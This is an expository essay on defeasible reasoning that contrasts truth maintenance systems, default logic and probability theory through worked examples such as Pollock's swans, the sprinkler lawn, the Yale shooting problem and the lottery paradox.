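Nixon's being a Republican is a reason to think that he is not a pacifist. Other information can weaken a conclusion without being a reason against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* gives an early example from Roderick Chisholm, who argued that if something looks red to me, I may presume that it is red. I may no longer presume this if I learn that all the light in the room is red, even though red things also look red in red light.

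A defeater is information that removes a conclusion, and Pollock built a theory on the distinction between two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to deny the conclusion. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the original reason supports the conclusion, but not a reason to think the conclusion false.

In Pollock's example, someone who has seen many swans, all of them white, concludes that all swans are white. Herbert, an ornithologist, says that this is false, and his statement is a rebutting defeater. Then Simon, who is very reliable, says that Herbert is incompetent. This undercuts the inference from Herbert's statement to its truth, so the original conclusion stands again, even though Simon's remark is no reason to think that all swans are white and Herbert may have been right by accident.

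A reason for a statement and a reason for its negation rebut each other, and each counts against every argument for the opposing conclusion. Undercutting weakens only one inference, and that inference does not weaken the undercutting reason in return. If a second ornithologist agrees with Herbert, Simon's remark therefore does not affect the second report.

In a TMS, the problem solver can give the node "not all swans are white" a justification with "Herbert denies it" on the in-list and "Herbert is incompetent" on the out-list. Simon's remark that Herbert is incompetent then makes the node out. Reiter's normal defaults can't represent an undercutter. The default "Herbert says p : p / p" is blocked only by information that contradicts p, and Herbert's incompetence doesn't contradict p. For his incompetence to block the inference, the default has to be "Herbert says p : p and Herbert is competent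 / p".

For a probabilist, a rebutting defeater is evidence against h, with a likelihood ratio below 1. A pure undercutter has no effect on h by itself, but it moves the likelihood ratio of the earlier evidence towards 1. Some information does both. If I learn that Herbert habitually lies about swans, his statement becomes evidence for the opposite of what he said.

Probabilities have an advantage when the reasons on the two sides differ in strength. Pollock imagines sitting in a windowless room when Jones comes in and says it is raining, and then Smith comes in and says it isn't. Pollock thinks we should withhold belief if the two are equally reliable and believe Jones if Jones is much more reliable. But Pollock concedes that his main theory works only when all reasons are equally good. He later rejected his 1995 attempt to account for strength and replaced it with another. According to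 *Defeasible Reasoning and Degrees of Justification*, most theories of defeasible reasoning ignore differences in strength.

Suppose the prior probability of rain is 0.3, Jones is right nine times out of ten, Smith is right three times out of four, and their errors are independent. Jones's report of rain has a likelihood ratio of 9, and Smith's report of no rain has a likelihood ratio of 1/3. The posterior odds of rain are therefore 3/7 × 9 × 1/3 = 9/7, which makes rain slightly more likely than not, with a probability of 0.56.

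Self-defeating arguments are also easier to handle with probabilities. In the Encyclopedia's example, Robert says that the elephant beside him looks pink, but his colour vision becomes unreliable in the presence of pink elephants. If we infer that the elephant is pink, we have a reason not to trust the inference. Written as TMS justifications, the argument forms a loop through one out-list, so no legal state exists. Pollock's theory treats the conclusion that the elephant is pink as defeated but keeps the belief that Robert said it looks pink.

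Suppose that pink elephants have a prior probability of 0.01, that Robert says "pink" half the time when the elephant is pink, and that he says it one time in a hundred when it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 50, so hearing Robert say "pink" raises the probability that the elephant is pink to about 0.34. There is no loop, because the figures already account for how Robert behaves in each case. Verheij's *Arguments and Their Strength* formalizes Pollock's reasons and defeaters, including self-defeat, within standard probability theory.

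### A witness who guessed

Suppose an event has a prior probability of 0.3. A witness reports it with probability 0.9 if it happened and 0.1 if it did not. The likelihood ratio is 9, so a report raises the odds from 3/7 to 27/7 and the probability to 27/34, or about 0.79. Then we learn that the witness saw nothing and guessed by tossing a coin. The coin was equally likely to produce a report whether or not the event happened, so the ratio is 1 and the probability returns to 0.3.

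To get this result by conditioning, the reasoner needs a model that allowed for guessing from the start. In one such model, a fifth of witnesses guess and the others are always right. A witness then reports an event that happened with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, and one that did not happen with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, as required. Over 1,000 cases:

| | Saw and reported it | Guessed and reported it | Did not report it | Total |
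|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event happened | 240 | 30 | 30 | 300 |
| Event did not happen | 0 | 70 | 630 | 700 |

Of the 340 reports, 270 are true, so the probability of the event given a report is 0.79. Of the 100 reports that were guesses, 30 are true, so learning that the witness guessed lowers the probability to 0.3. Learning that the witness saw what happened raises it to 1. Before the report, knowing whether the witness guesses would not have changed the probability of the event. This dependence, which arises only after the report, is called explaining away.

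The reasoner continues to believe that the witness gave the report. This fits McGrath's account in *Undercutting Defeat*, where the ground for a belief remains after defeat but no longer justifies the belief.

In a truth maintenance system, "the event happened" has a justification with "the witness reports it" on the in-list and "the witness guessed" on the out-list. Once "the witness guessed" comes in, "the event happened" goes out. Both this system and a probabilistic model must include the possibility of guessing in advance, but the probabilistic model must also specify how often it occurs.

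McGrath also counts a reduction in support as defeat, which has no equivalent in a TMS. Suppose we learn that the witness did see something, but at dusk, when witnesses report correctly only 60 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and the probability falls from 0.79 to 0.39. A TMS user must either put "it was dusk" on the out-list, so that dusk removes the witness's support entirely, or leave it off, so that dusk has no effect.

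Two independent witnesses, each with a likelihood ratio of 9, raise the probability to 0.97. If one of them turns out to have guessed, the probability falls back to 0.79. In a TMS with a separate justification for each witness, the node is labelled "in" throughout.

### Having no reason and having a low probability

After the news about the guess, the probabilist gives the event a probability of 0.3 and its negation 0.7, which would be a good basis for a bet. The TMS has both nodes out, which gives no basis for a bet on either side.

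Dubois and Prade argue that no single probability distribution can represent ignorance. Suppose we know only that a counter is red, blue or green. We have no more reason to accept "the counter is red" than "the counter is blue" or "the counter is not red". If equal ignorance meant equal probability, all these statements would have the same probability. But the probability of "not red" is the sum of the probabilities of blue and green, so they can all be equal only if each is 0, and then the probabilities of the three colours cannot add up to 1. In a TMS, the nodes for all these statements can be out.

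A probabilist can reply that the whole distribution represents a reasoner's state of mind. Suppose one coin is known to be fair and another is equally likely to have any bias. The probability of heads is 0.5 for both, but after each coin lands heads once, it stays at 0.5 for the fair coin and rises to 2/3 for the other. The probability changes more easily with evidence when the reasoner is ignorant of the bias. This is a good reply, although it still assumes a definite distribution over the possible biases. Dubois and Prade regard extra layers of probability as a complication, and doubt that people can put numbers on their uncertainty about probabilities.

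The probability of an event can also hide conflict in the evidence. If one witness reports the event and an equally reliable witness denies it, their likelihood ratios of 9 and 1/9 cancel and the probability stays at 0.3, whereas a TMS could have both nodes in. The conflict still shows in the full probability distribution, where the probability that at least one witness is wrong rises from 0.19 to 1.

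### Certainties that never come down

Strict conditioning gives the evidence a probability of 1, and any statement with probability 1 stays at 1 whatever else the reasoner learns.

A second limit is that a reasoner can't condition on evidence e when P(e) = 0, because the definition of P(h | e) divides by P(e). Evidence with probability 0 can still occur. If a dart can land anywhere along a line, with no point favoured, each exact point has probability 0, yet the dart lands on one of them. Mathematicians can define conditional probabilities for such cases, but the reasoner has to supply them as further inputs, since the ordinary probabilities don't determine them.

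Conditioning cannot undo certainty or use evidence that has probability 0, so it cannot correct a mistaken premise. Suppose a reasoner hears that a witness reported an event, conditions on that report and gives the event a probability of 0.79. Later a recording shows that the witness denied it. The denial now has probability 0, so the reasoner cannot condition on it and remains certain of a report that was never made. The user of a truth maintenance system could withdraw the false premise.

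The remedy within probability theory is to separate a report from the fact reported. Suppose the reasoner learns of the testimony from a clerk's note, and such notes are right 98 per cent of the time. The reasoner should condition on "the note records a report". The probability that the witness reported the event is then 0.96, and the probability of the event is 0.77. If a recording that is right 999 times in 1,000 shows a denial, the odds on a report shrink by a factor of 999, and the probability of the event drops to about 0.06. The reasoner's remaining certainty about what the note contained is harmless because the note did contain it.

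Allowing for an error in the note requires a larger model. Someone could also have misread the note, and the reasoner can add another level for that, but it must eventually treat something as certain. Alternatively, a program can store the original distribution separately from the list of evidence and recalculate from the start when the user deletes an item. This gives the right answers, but the user must choose what to delete, because the rules of probability don't determine it.

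Forgetting raises the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes Bill, who is certain one evening that he is having spaghetti for dinner and a year later has no idea what he ate. His loss of certainty is reasonable, but conditioning cannot account for it.

Conditioning on a statement that already has probability 1 has no effect, so it cannot represent how a known fact comes to support a theory. In 1915 Einstein worked out that general relativity implied an oddity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for at least fifty years. He became more confident in the theory, although he had no new observations to condition on. Some probabilists reply that he learned a logical fact, that the theory implies the data. This reply requires relaxing the usual axioms, which give logical truths probability 1 from the outset. In a TMS, by contrast,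 the problem solver can connect two old nodes with a new justification at any time.

### Jeffrey's rule

Richard Jeffrey proposed a rule for updating beliefs on uncertain evidence. In his example, a gambler believes that a horse named Mudrunner does very well on muddy courses. The gambler sees a cloudy sky and becomes more confident, but not certain, that the course will be muddy. The gambler has learned nothing for certain, except perhaps exactly how the sky looked, which few people could put into words.

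Let q be the new probability of e that results directly from the experience. Jeffrey's rule sets the new probability of any statement h to

P_new(h) = P_old(h | e) × q + P_old(h | not-e) × (1 − q).

The probabilities of h given e and given not-e stay the same, and only their weights change. Suppose Mudrunner wins with probability 0.6 on a muddy course and 0.1 on a dry one. If the gambler's probability for mud rises from 0.2 to 0.8, the probability of a win rises from 0.2 to 0.5. If q is 1, the rule reduces to ordinary conditioning.

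With q below 1, the gambler can revise their beliefs later. If the sky clears and the probability of mud drops to 0.1, the probability of a win falls to 0.15. Jeffrey's rule thus avoids creating certainties. It doesn't help a reasoner who has already given e a probability of 0, because P(h | e) is then undefined.

According to one argument, a reasoner who doesn't use Jeffrey conditionalization when the conditional probabilities should stay fixed will accept a series of bets that is sure to lose money. But Trpin (2019), in *Jeffrey Conditionalization*, argues that the rule isn't always safe, even for some sequences of uncertain observations that are not misleading.

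Because q is the probability the reasoner ends up with, it mixes the strength of the new evidence with what the reasoner already believed. If a forecast sets the probability of mud at 0.8 and a groundsman's remark then sets it at 0.3, the result is 0.3, but in the opposite order it is 0.8. Likelihood ratios avoid this problem because they can be multiplied in any order. For example, the gambler's glance at the sky moved the odds on mud from 1/4 to 4, so the evidence could be recorded as a factor of 16.

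Jonathan Weisberg raised a deeper objection about undercutting. A jelly bean looks red, so a reasoner raises the probability that it is red from 0.3 to, say, 0.8. Before the look, the bean's colour was independent of whether the lighting was deceptive. Jeffrey's rule does not change the probability of deceptive lighting given red or given not red, so lighting and colour remain independent after the look. If the reasoner then learns that the lighting *is* deceptive, the probability of red stays at 0.8 when it should fall. The rule therefore fails in the kind of case that Chisholm described.

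Miller replies that conditioning is only one part of a Bayesian account of learning from perception, and that the other part need not preserve independence. For example, the look might directly affect the combinations of colour and lighting:

| | Red | Not red |
|---|---|---|
| Normal lighting | 0.77 | 0.13 |
| Deceptive lighting | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The probability of red is still 0.8 and that of deceptive lighting is still 0.1, but the probability of red given deceptive lighting is now only 0.03/0.10, or 0.3. Learning that the lighting is deceptive would therefore lower the probability of red, as an undercutter should. However, Jeffrey's rule does not supply these four numbers. Somebody has to work out beforehand that the lighting matters and by how much, just as whoever writes a default has to write in its exceptions.

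## Detachment and the direction of causes

Defaults and probabilities also differ in how one conclusion leads to the next. Default rules allow detachment, which means drawing a conclusion from a rule and then using it without looking back at the evidence for it. For example, a reasoner that believes the grass is wet, and has the default "if the grass is wet, it rained", may conclude that it rained unless something it knows counts against that. It can then use "it rained" in another rule without asking why it believed that the grass was wet.

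With a conditional probability, whether a reasoner can detach the conclusion depends on what else it knows. If P(rain | wet grass) is 0.9, a reasoner may give rain a probability of 0.9 only if it knows that the grass is wet and knows nothing else relevant. If it has also learned a fact k, it needs P(rain | wet grass and k), which cannot be determined from the 0.9 alone.

Deduction has two properties that plausible reasoning lacks, according to course slides from UC Irvine (2013). One is locality, which is monotonicity applied to a single rule. The other is detachment, which means that if K leads to P and P leads to Q, then K leads to Q. Default logic gives up locality but keeps detachment as long as no exception turns up.

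### The wet lawn

Suppose a reasoner has two sensible defaults, "if the sprinkler was on, the grass is wet" and "if the grass is wet, it rained". If it learns that the sprinkler was on, it can chain them and conclude that it rained. Nothing it knows contradicts either step, so Reiter's logic gives a single extension, which includes "it rained", and a truth maintenance system labels that node "in".

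For the probabilities, suppose that it rains on 30 per cent of nights, that the sprinkler runs on 5 per cent of nights regardless of the rain, and that the grass is wet in the morning if either happened and dry otherwise. Over 1,000 nights:

| | Rain | No rain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprinkler on | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Sprinkler off | 285 | 665 | 950 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Both defaults are reliable. The grass was wet after all 50 nights with the sprinkler on, and it rained on 300 of the 335 nights that left the grass wet, so P(rain | wet) is 0.90. But it rained on only 15 of the 50 sprinkler nights, so P(rain | wet and sprinkler) is 0.30, the same as the prior probability of rain.

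A person who sees wet grass should therefore raise the probability of rain from 0.30 to 0.90, then lower it back to 0.30 after noticing that the sprinkler was on. This drop is explaining away, as in the case of the witness who guessed. Evidence for one of two possible causes of an observed effect lowers the probability of the other. The wet grass also raises the probability that the sprinkler was on from 0.05 to 0.15, and learning that it rained lowers that probability back to 0.05.

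Attaching strengths to the rules does not solve the problem. Course notes from UC Davis give the sprinkler rule a strength of 0.9, as an expert system would. If the rule from wet grass to rain had the same strength, a program that multiplied strengths along the chain would give rain 0.81 whenever the sprinkler was on. In a similar example in the slides from UC Irvine, a radio report of an earthquake makes it more credible that a burglar alarm went off, but less credible that there was a burglary. A rule from alarm to burglary therefore cannot mean that whatever supports the alarm also supports the burglary.

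### Causal and evidential rules

A designer could add an exception to the rule about wet grass, "unless the sprinkler was on". Pearl (1987), in *Embracing Causality in Formal Reasoning*, argues against this kind of repair with an example about a boy, Joe. By default, we infer that Joe is over 7 if he can read and write. If Joe recites Shakespeare, we infer that he can read, and then that he is over 7. If we learn instead that his father is a professor of English, we again infer that he can read, but this gives us no reason to think he is over 7.

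To block the second inference, the designer would have to add exceptions for professors' children and for everything else that helps small children read. But if a test shows that Joe reads like a ten-year-old, we should conclude that he is over 7 even if his father is a professor, and the exception would prevent this. The inference should depend on how we came to believe that Joe can read.

Pearl therefore proposes marking each default as causal or evidential. A causal rule leads from a cause to an expected effect, as from fire to smoke, and an evidential rule leads from an effect to its explanation, as from smoke to fire. The reasoner also marks its beliefs, treating a belief as merely predicted if every way of establishing it ends with a causal rule. Observations count as evidential.

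| | Starting from an evidential belief | Starting from a merely predicted belief |
|---|---|---|
| Causal rule | Predicted conclusion | Predicted conclusion |
| Evidential rule | Evidential conclusion | No conclusion |

If the grass looks cold and shiny, the reasoner infers by an evidential rule that the grass is wet. From this, the reasoner can infer rain and predict that anyone who walks across the lawn will get wet shoes. If the reasoner knows only that the sprinkler was on, it can predict wet grass and wet shoes but can't infer rain. Rules can also run in both directions between the same two statements, because a prediction can't be used as evidence for its own cause.

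The marks block bad inferences, but they do not withdraw a good inference when later evidence undermines it. Pearl would like a known cause to suppress rival explanations automatically. For example, a car that won't start suggests a dead battery. If we learn that the starter has burned out, we drop the battery theory, but if the driver's wife reports that the car won't start, we keep it. Both reports make it credible that the car won't start, but only the burned-out starter is a cause. A program that recorded whether each rule runs from cause to effect or from effect to cause could distinguish the two cases without a list of exceptions.

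However, the father's profession is also a cause, but a weaker one, and it shouldn't cancel the inference from Joe's reading test. A burned-out starter guarantees that the car won't start, while having a professor as a father only helps a child read. Strength also matters in the sprinkler example. Suppose a faulty sprinkler wets the grass only one time in ten. Wet grass then gives rain a probability of 0.99, and learning that the sprinkler was on lowers it to 0.81 instead of 0.30. Pearl concedes that rules without a measure of strength cannot make this distinction, though he expects that a rough grading would give most of the benefit.

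Another option, described in slides by Poole and Mackworth (2010), is to write rules only from causes to effects and reason with them in two ways. Default reasoning predicts effects, and abduction explains observations by looking for assumptions that would imply them. No rule leads from wet grass to rain, so the faulty chain cannot start. If someone sees wet grass, abduction yields rain and the sprinkler as possible explanations, and if the sprinkler is already known to have run, the wet grass needs no further explanation. This reproduces explaining away, but without numbers it gives no reason to prefer rain to the sprinkler before either is known.

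### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network encodes the same information in a diagram with numbers. Each variable has a node, and arrows lead to it from the variables that directly influence it, called its parents. The arrows never form a loop. Each node also has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values, and the joint distribution is the product of the table entries:

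P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ).

Pearl and Russell (2010), in *Bayesian Networks*, trace such diagrams back to the geneticist Sewall Wright and read the arrows as causal connections. The mathematics allows other arrows, but causal ones usually keep the tables small. For the lawn, arrows run from rain and from the sprinkler to wet grass, and from wet grass to shiny grass and to wet shoes. The tables need one number each for rain and the sprinkler, four for wet grass, and two each for its effects, for a total of 10. An unrestricted distribution over five yes-or-no variables needs 31. Kinney, in *Causal Structures for Evidential Reasoning*, introduces Pearl's 1986 article on these networks by observing that people seem to update their beliefs in a roughly probabilistic way with little effort. This would be surprising if they had to consult a table that doubled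 in size with every new variable.

The tables have no entry for the probability of rain given wet grass. The program calculates it from them when needed, using all the available evidence, so it has no evidential rule from which to detach a conclusion. Because no arrow connects rain and the sprinkler, the two are independent until someone learns whether the grass is wet.

Pearl's algorithm gives each node two quantities, one for the support it receives from its causes and one for the support it receives from its effects. If nobody has observed the grass or anything that depends on it, the support from its effects is neutral, and evidence about the sprinkler changes the probability that the shoes are wet but not the probability that it rained. Once someone observes that the grass is wet, evidence for one cause makes the other less probable. By contrast, wet shoes make it more probable that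 the grass is shiny until someone establishes that the grass is wet, after which they have no further effect on that probability.

Joe's story could be drawn in the same way, with his age and his father's profession as two causes of his reading. Somebody would then have to decide how likely a six-year-old is to read if his father is a professor, and how likely if his father is not.

### The Yale shooting problem

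The most famous difficulty in default reasoning also concerns the direction of causes. Logicians had hoped to solve the frame problem, the need to state everything that an action leaves unchanged, with the single default that facts persist. Hanks and McDermott, at Yale, tested this approach on a very short story in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem* (1986). A revised version, *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection*, appeared in *Artificial Intelligence* in 1987.

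Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a victim. There are four axioms:

1. The victim is alive at the start.
2. After anyone loads the gun, it is loaded.
3. If the gun is loaded, shooting leaves the victim dead, and is an exception to the victim's staying alive.
4. A fact that holds before an event still holds after it, unless the event is an exception for that fact.

The only default is that no event is an exception for any fact. It applies separately to each fact, event and moment. Everyone expects the victim to die, but the theory has two extensions:

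| | After loading | After waiting | After shooting | The one exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | alive, loaded | alive, loaded | dead | Shooting ends "alive" |
| Unwanted | alive, loaded | alive, not loaded | alive | Waiting ends "loaded" |

To build the intended extension, Hanks and McDermott apply the default from the earliest event onwards. Loading and waiting are not exceptions, so the gun is still loaded when the shot comes, and axiom 3 makes the shot an exception. They build the other extension by starting at the end and assuming that the shot is not an exception, so the victim survives. By the contrapositive of axiom 3, the gun was not loaded when the shot came. It was loaded before the wait, so by axiom 4 the wait must have been an exception. Each extension contains one exception, where applying the default would cause a contradiction, so Reiter's definition accepts both.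 A sceptical reasoner therefore cannot conclude whether the victim lives or dies.

Nixon's two extensions came from two conflicting rules, whereas here a single default conflicts with itself through axiom 3. The mistake resembles the one in the lawn example. The reasoner assumes, without having seen it, that the victim survives, and then uses this prediction as evidence about the cause. Hanks and McDermott found the same result with circumscription, McDermott's own logic and another way of representing time, so switching to any of these does not help.

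### Repairs

The first repairs put the order of events into the logic. Yoav Shoham's chronological minimality selects the outcome in which exceptions come as late as possible, so the gun stays loaded and the shot kills. Vladimir Lifschitz changed circumscription so that it rules out exceptions one at a time, in an order the user specifies. Both methods predict the death. But Hanks and McDermott point out that facts do not always persist, and that if several years passed between the wait and the shot, one should doubt that the gun was still loaded. Delaying every exception also explains events poorly. If the shooter waited three times and the victim survived, chronological minimality would place the unloading during the third wait only because it came last.

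Baker and Ginsberg, in *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, start from the idea that whether a situation is abnormal should not depend on how it came about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* describes a version by Baker with an axiom that a situation exists for every combination of facts, including combinations that never arise in the story. Every model therefore has a situation with a live victim and a loaded gun, in which shooting kills. That death counts as an exception in every model, so a gun that unloads itself adds an exception without avoiding one.

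Causal theories, which Hector Geffner and others developed from about 1990, rule out the unwanted extension because nothing in it causes the gun to become unloaded. In Hudson Turner's version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the true facts must be exactly the caused ones. Initial facts and the effects of actions count as caused. A fact that was caused before an event and still holds afterwards also counts as caused afterwards. The gun being unloaded after the wait fits none of these descriptions.

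Turner's laws also have a direction. Suppose a car's engine runs if the ignition is on and the battery is good. In classical logic, it follows that if the ignition is on and the engine is not running, the battery is dead. This inference is useful for explaining a failure, but a program that used it for prediction could conclude that turning the key of a sound car will kill the battery, since the engine was not running before and the program assumes that facts persist. Turner writes the law so that it does not allow this backward inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leora Morgenstern objected that causal theories do not explain past events adequately, which is a natural weakness in a logic designed to reason from causes to effects.

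Truth maintenance systems avoid the trouble without modification, as Paul Morris observed in 1987. The node "the gun is loaded after the wait" has "it was loaded before" on its in-list and "someone unloaded it" on its out-list. The node "the shot kills" has the loaded gun on its in-list, and "the victim survives" has "the shot kills" on its out-list. Justifications work only forwards, so there is one legal state, and the victim dies in it. Mott ran a version in the programming language Prolog and also got the right answer, but he did not know how to characterise the extra process that selected it. The explanation is probably the same, since Prolog's rules also run in one direction.

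A reasoner who sees the victim walk away needs to argue from effect to cause, which Doyle's TMS can do by backtracking. If the user enters "the victim is alive" as a premise and the problem solver marks its conflict with "the shot kills" as a contradiction, the TMS traces the conflict to the assumption that nobody unloaded the gun and retracts that assumption. The system thus uses justifications to make predictions and contradictions to reason back from evidence, which is close to the separation that Pearl wanted.

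Reiter's logic can do the same if axiom 3 is written as a one-way rule of inference. The problem came less from defaults than from combining them with classical implications, which always work in both directions. Bochman (2023), in *Default Logic as a Species of Causal Reasoning*, takes this furthest by translating default logic into a calculus of causal rules and back. He shows that Pearl's structural equation models, in which each variable is a function of its causes, are default theories of this kind. The two traditions therefore agree about direction once their rules are written in a common form.

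### McDermott's change of mind

Hanks and McDermott concluded from the shooting example that it was wishful thinking to claim circumscription solved the frame problem, and the newer, more elaborate versions did not impress them. In their view, the ordering of events was the real theory of reasoning, and the logical axiom was a decoration designed afterwards to produce conclusions already justified on other grounds. Mott quotes a similar complaint from their 1987 article, that people could use circumscription only by deciding what conclusion they wanted and then checking that it followed.

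McDermott, a founder of the field, soon went further. His 1987 essay *A Critique of Pure Reason* attacked the view that most reasoning is deductive and that logic is the proper theory of thinking. Israel (1987), in *On McDermott's First Critique*, compared people who turn against logic to ex-Communists and defrocked priests, but allowed that McDermott was too reasonable to have rejected it altogether.

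McDermott's former co-author, Doyle (1987), also replied. In *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, he largely agreed with McDermott's criticisms but thought the despair unnecessary. He held that reasoning is something an agent does, so its steps should be rational, and that rational steps are seldom deductions. On this view, a default is a preference for making a certain assumption, and a justification is an intention to draw a certain conclusion under certain conditions. This suits a scheduling program whose default of meeting on Wednesday reflects a preference, but it is less helpful with the Yale shooting problem, because whether a gun stays loaded does not depend on anyone's preferences.

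Mott's defence was more modest. He suggested that common sense may be the joint effect of many simple mechanisms, each worth studying, and that the mistake was to expect any one of them to do everything. The later repairs partly support his view, since they keep a default of persistence and add a separate account of causes.

### The shooting in probabilities

For a probabilistic version, suppose that a loaded gun stays loaded through the wait with probability 0.99 and that a shot from a loaded gun kills with probability 0.99. An empty gun never kills, and nothing else threatens the victim. Over 10,000 such stories:

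| | Victim dies | Victim survives |
|---|---|---|
| Gun still loaded | 9,801 | 99 |
| Gun unloaded | 0 | 100 |

Before anyone looks at the victim, the probability of death is 0.98 and the probability that the gun unloaded itself is 0.01. If the victim is then seen alive, the probability that the gun was loaded drops from 0.99 to 99/199, or about one half. The same four joint probabilities serve for both prediction and explanation.

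The answer of one half depends on the two failure rates being equal. If loaded shots killed 999 times in 1,000, the probability that the gun had been loaded would drop to 0.09. If instead the gun stayed loaded 999 times in 1,000, it would drop only to 0.91. Few people know either rate, but a rough comparison of the two is enough here.

The calculation also needs a causal assumption. Multiplying 0.99 by 0.99 is correct only if a gun is as likely to stay loaded when a shot follows as when it does not. The probability axioms do not guarantee this. They also allow a town where people who wait before shooting nearly always have empty guns, which would make the unwanted story the usual one. A modeller rules this out because a shot cannot affect whether the gun was loaded beforehand, and Shoham relied on much the same knowledge when he ordered the exceptions by time.

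The repaired logics agree with the probabilities on prediction, apart from the remaining 2 per cent. If a loaded shot is certain to kill, they also agree that a surviving victim means the gun was unloaded. They disagree when it is also only a default that a loaded shot kills. Reiter's logic then has two extensions, one with an empty gun and one with a failed shot, so a sceptical reasoner is undecided. This resembles a probability of one half, but the reasoner would be undecided whatever the failure rates were. Chronological minimality always concludes that the shot failed, because the shot came later. Doyle's backtracking does too, because it retracts the last assumption in the argument and keeps the earlier one about the gun.

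The methods also differ when the wait is long. If each wait carries a 1 per cent chance that the gun becomes unloaded, the probability that it is still loaded falls below one half after 69 waits. Under the default of persistence, the gun is presumed loaded after any number of waits. An author can add an exception for long delays, but then has to choose how many waits it takes to drop the belief.

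## Acceptance: from high probability to flat belief

At a 1 per cent risk per wait, the probability that the gun is still loaded is 0.904 after ten waits and 0.895 after eleven. A reasoner who flatly believes every statement with a probability of at least 0.9 would drop the belief at the eleventh wait, without anyone having to write an exception for long delays. Philosophers call believing a statement flatly, rather than to a degree, acceptance. If a probability threshold is the right rule for acceptance, a default conclusion is just a statement whose probability is high enough.

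### Opinions and beliefs

Doyle took a different view in his 1979 article, borrowing a distinction from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. For Dennett, beliefs come in degrees, while an opinion is a sentence that a person has decided to count as true. Doyle's TMS revises opinions. Because opinions are binary, one new fact may overturn many of them at once, as when the rule against Wednesdays removed both the day and the time of the meeting.

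This leaves open when a reasoner should form an opinion, and some philosophers doubt that people need both degrees of belief and flat belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief*, Richard Jeffrey thought that degrees of belief had absorbed whatever was useful in the ordinary notion. Gilbert Harman held nearly the opposite view, that people mostly have yes-or-no beliefs and that the strength of a belief is how hard it would be to give up. Julia Staffel's reply to Harman is that a belief held to a lower degree can be harder to change. In her example, someone will draw two million marbles from a jar of red and black ones in unknown proportions. After 20 draws, 19 of them black, the probability that the last marble will be black is about 0.95. After a million draws, 900,000 of them black, it is only 0.9, but hardly anything could change it.

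### What a threshold allows

Suppose a reasoner may infer h from e whenever P(h | e) is at least t, for some fixed t above one half. Richard Foley named the idea behind this rule the Lockean thesis, after John Locke. The rule is non-monotonic, as Tweety's case showed for Morgan's version with a threshold of 0.5.

Hawthorne and Makinson (2007), in *The quantitative/qualitative watershed for rules of uncertain inference*, chart which rules of inference hold for probabilities and which hold only for qualitative reasoning. Thresholds obey weakened forms of three rules in System P, the set of rules that many theories of defaults share:

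| Rule | Thresholds obey it if | They can break it if |
|---|---|---|
| Combine two conclusions | one of them is certain | both are merely probable |
| Add a conclusion to the premises and keep the others | the reasoner accepts the conclusions jointly | it accepts them only separately |
| Infer from "a or b" what follows from each | a and b exclude each other | a and b overlap |

The professor and her office light illustrate the second rule. With a threshold of 0.95, the reasoner believes that she is at work and that the light is on. On seeing the light, it may have to lower the probability that she is at work to 0.947, and this small drop is enough to remove the flat belief. For the third rule, suppose two committees share nine members, who all voted yes, and each has one other member, who voted no. Nine of the ten members of each committee voted yes, but only nine of the eleven people on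 the two committees together did.

If the reasoner could always combine its conclusions, the other two failures would disappear as well. Accepting two conclusions separately would then mean accepting them jointly, which is all the second rule needs, and a slightly longer argument recovers the third. Most of the difference between thresholds and default logic therefore comes from whether separately accepted conclusions can always be combined.

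### The lottery and the preface

Kyburg published the standard example in 1961. A lottery has 1,000 tickets, exactly one of which will win, and the threshold for belief is 0.99. Each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing, so the reasoner believes of each one that it will lose. The reasoner also believes that one of them will win, and these 1,001 beliefs cannot all be true.

The probability that k particular tickets all lose is 1 − k/1,000. The reasoner therefore accepts that the first ten tickets lose (probability 0.990) but not that the first eleven do (0.989). Raising the threshold t does not avoid the paradox, because it arises in any lottery with at least 1/(1 − t) tickets. The paradox shows that a fixed threshold below 1 cannot be sufficient for belief if beliefs must be consistent and closed under conjunction. It does not rule out a threshold that varies with the probabilities.

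Setting the threshold at exactly 1 also avoids the problem, but it has drawbacks. The Encyclopedia cites an objection by Jonathan Roorda, who fully believes that Millard Fillmore was the thirteenth American president. If full belief meant probability 1, he ought to bet a million dollars on it to win one dollar, and he could never give up the belief by conditioning.

In Makinson's preface paradox, which doesn't depend on a game of chance, an author has checked every claim in a book and believes each one, but admits in the preface that the book must contain a mistake. If the book makes 500 independent claims, each with probability 0.99, the probability that they are all true is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007. Every claim therefore meets the 0.99 threshold, and so does "at least one of these is false".

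How much can go wrong in combining beliefs has an exact limit. Call 1 − P(p) the uncertainty of p. If some premises together imply a conclusion, the conclusion can be false only when at least one premise is false, so

uncertainty of the conclusion ≤ sum of the uncertainties of the premises.

If ten premises each have probability 0.99, their conjunction has a probability of at least 0.90. With a hundred such premises, the minimum is zero. The lottery reaches this minimum because no two of the statements "this ticket loses" can be false together. If the ten premises were independent, their conjunction would have a probability of about 0.904, and if they could be false only together, it would be 0.99. Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, therefore proposes keeping conjunction as a "lossy" rule.

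All the uncertainties must be relative to the same evidence. In the lawn example, "the grass is dry or it rained" has a probability of 0.965 before anyone looks. Once the reasoner knows that the sprinkler was on, that probability falls to 0.30, and the bound does not support inferring rain from the sprinkler being on.

### The lottery among defaults

The 1969 AI article in which McCarthy and Hayes raised the frame problem also contains an operator meaning "probably". Their rules make a conclusion probable whenever it follows from premises that are each probable. *Probabilistic and Non-Monotonic Inference* (2013) points out that this too yields a lottery paradox. The 1969 article dismissed numerical probabilities as "epistemologically inadequate".

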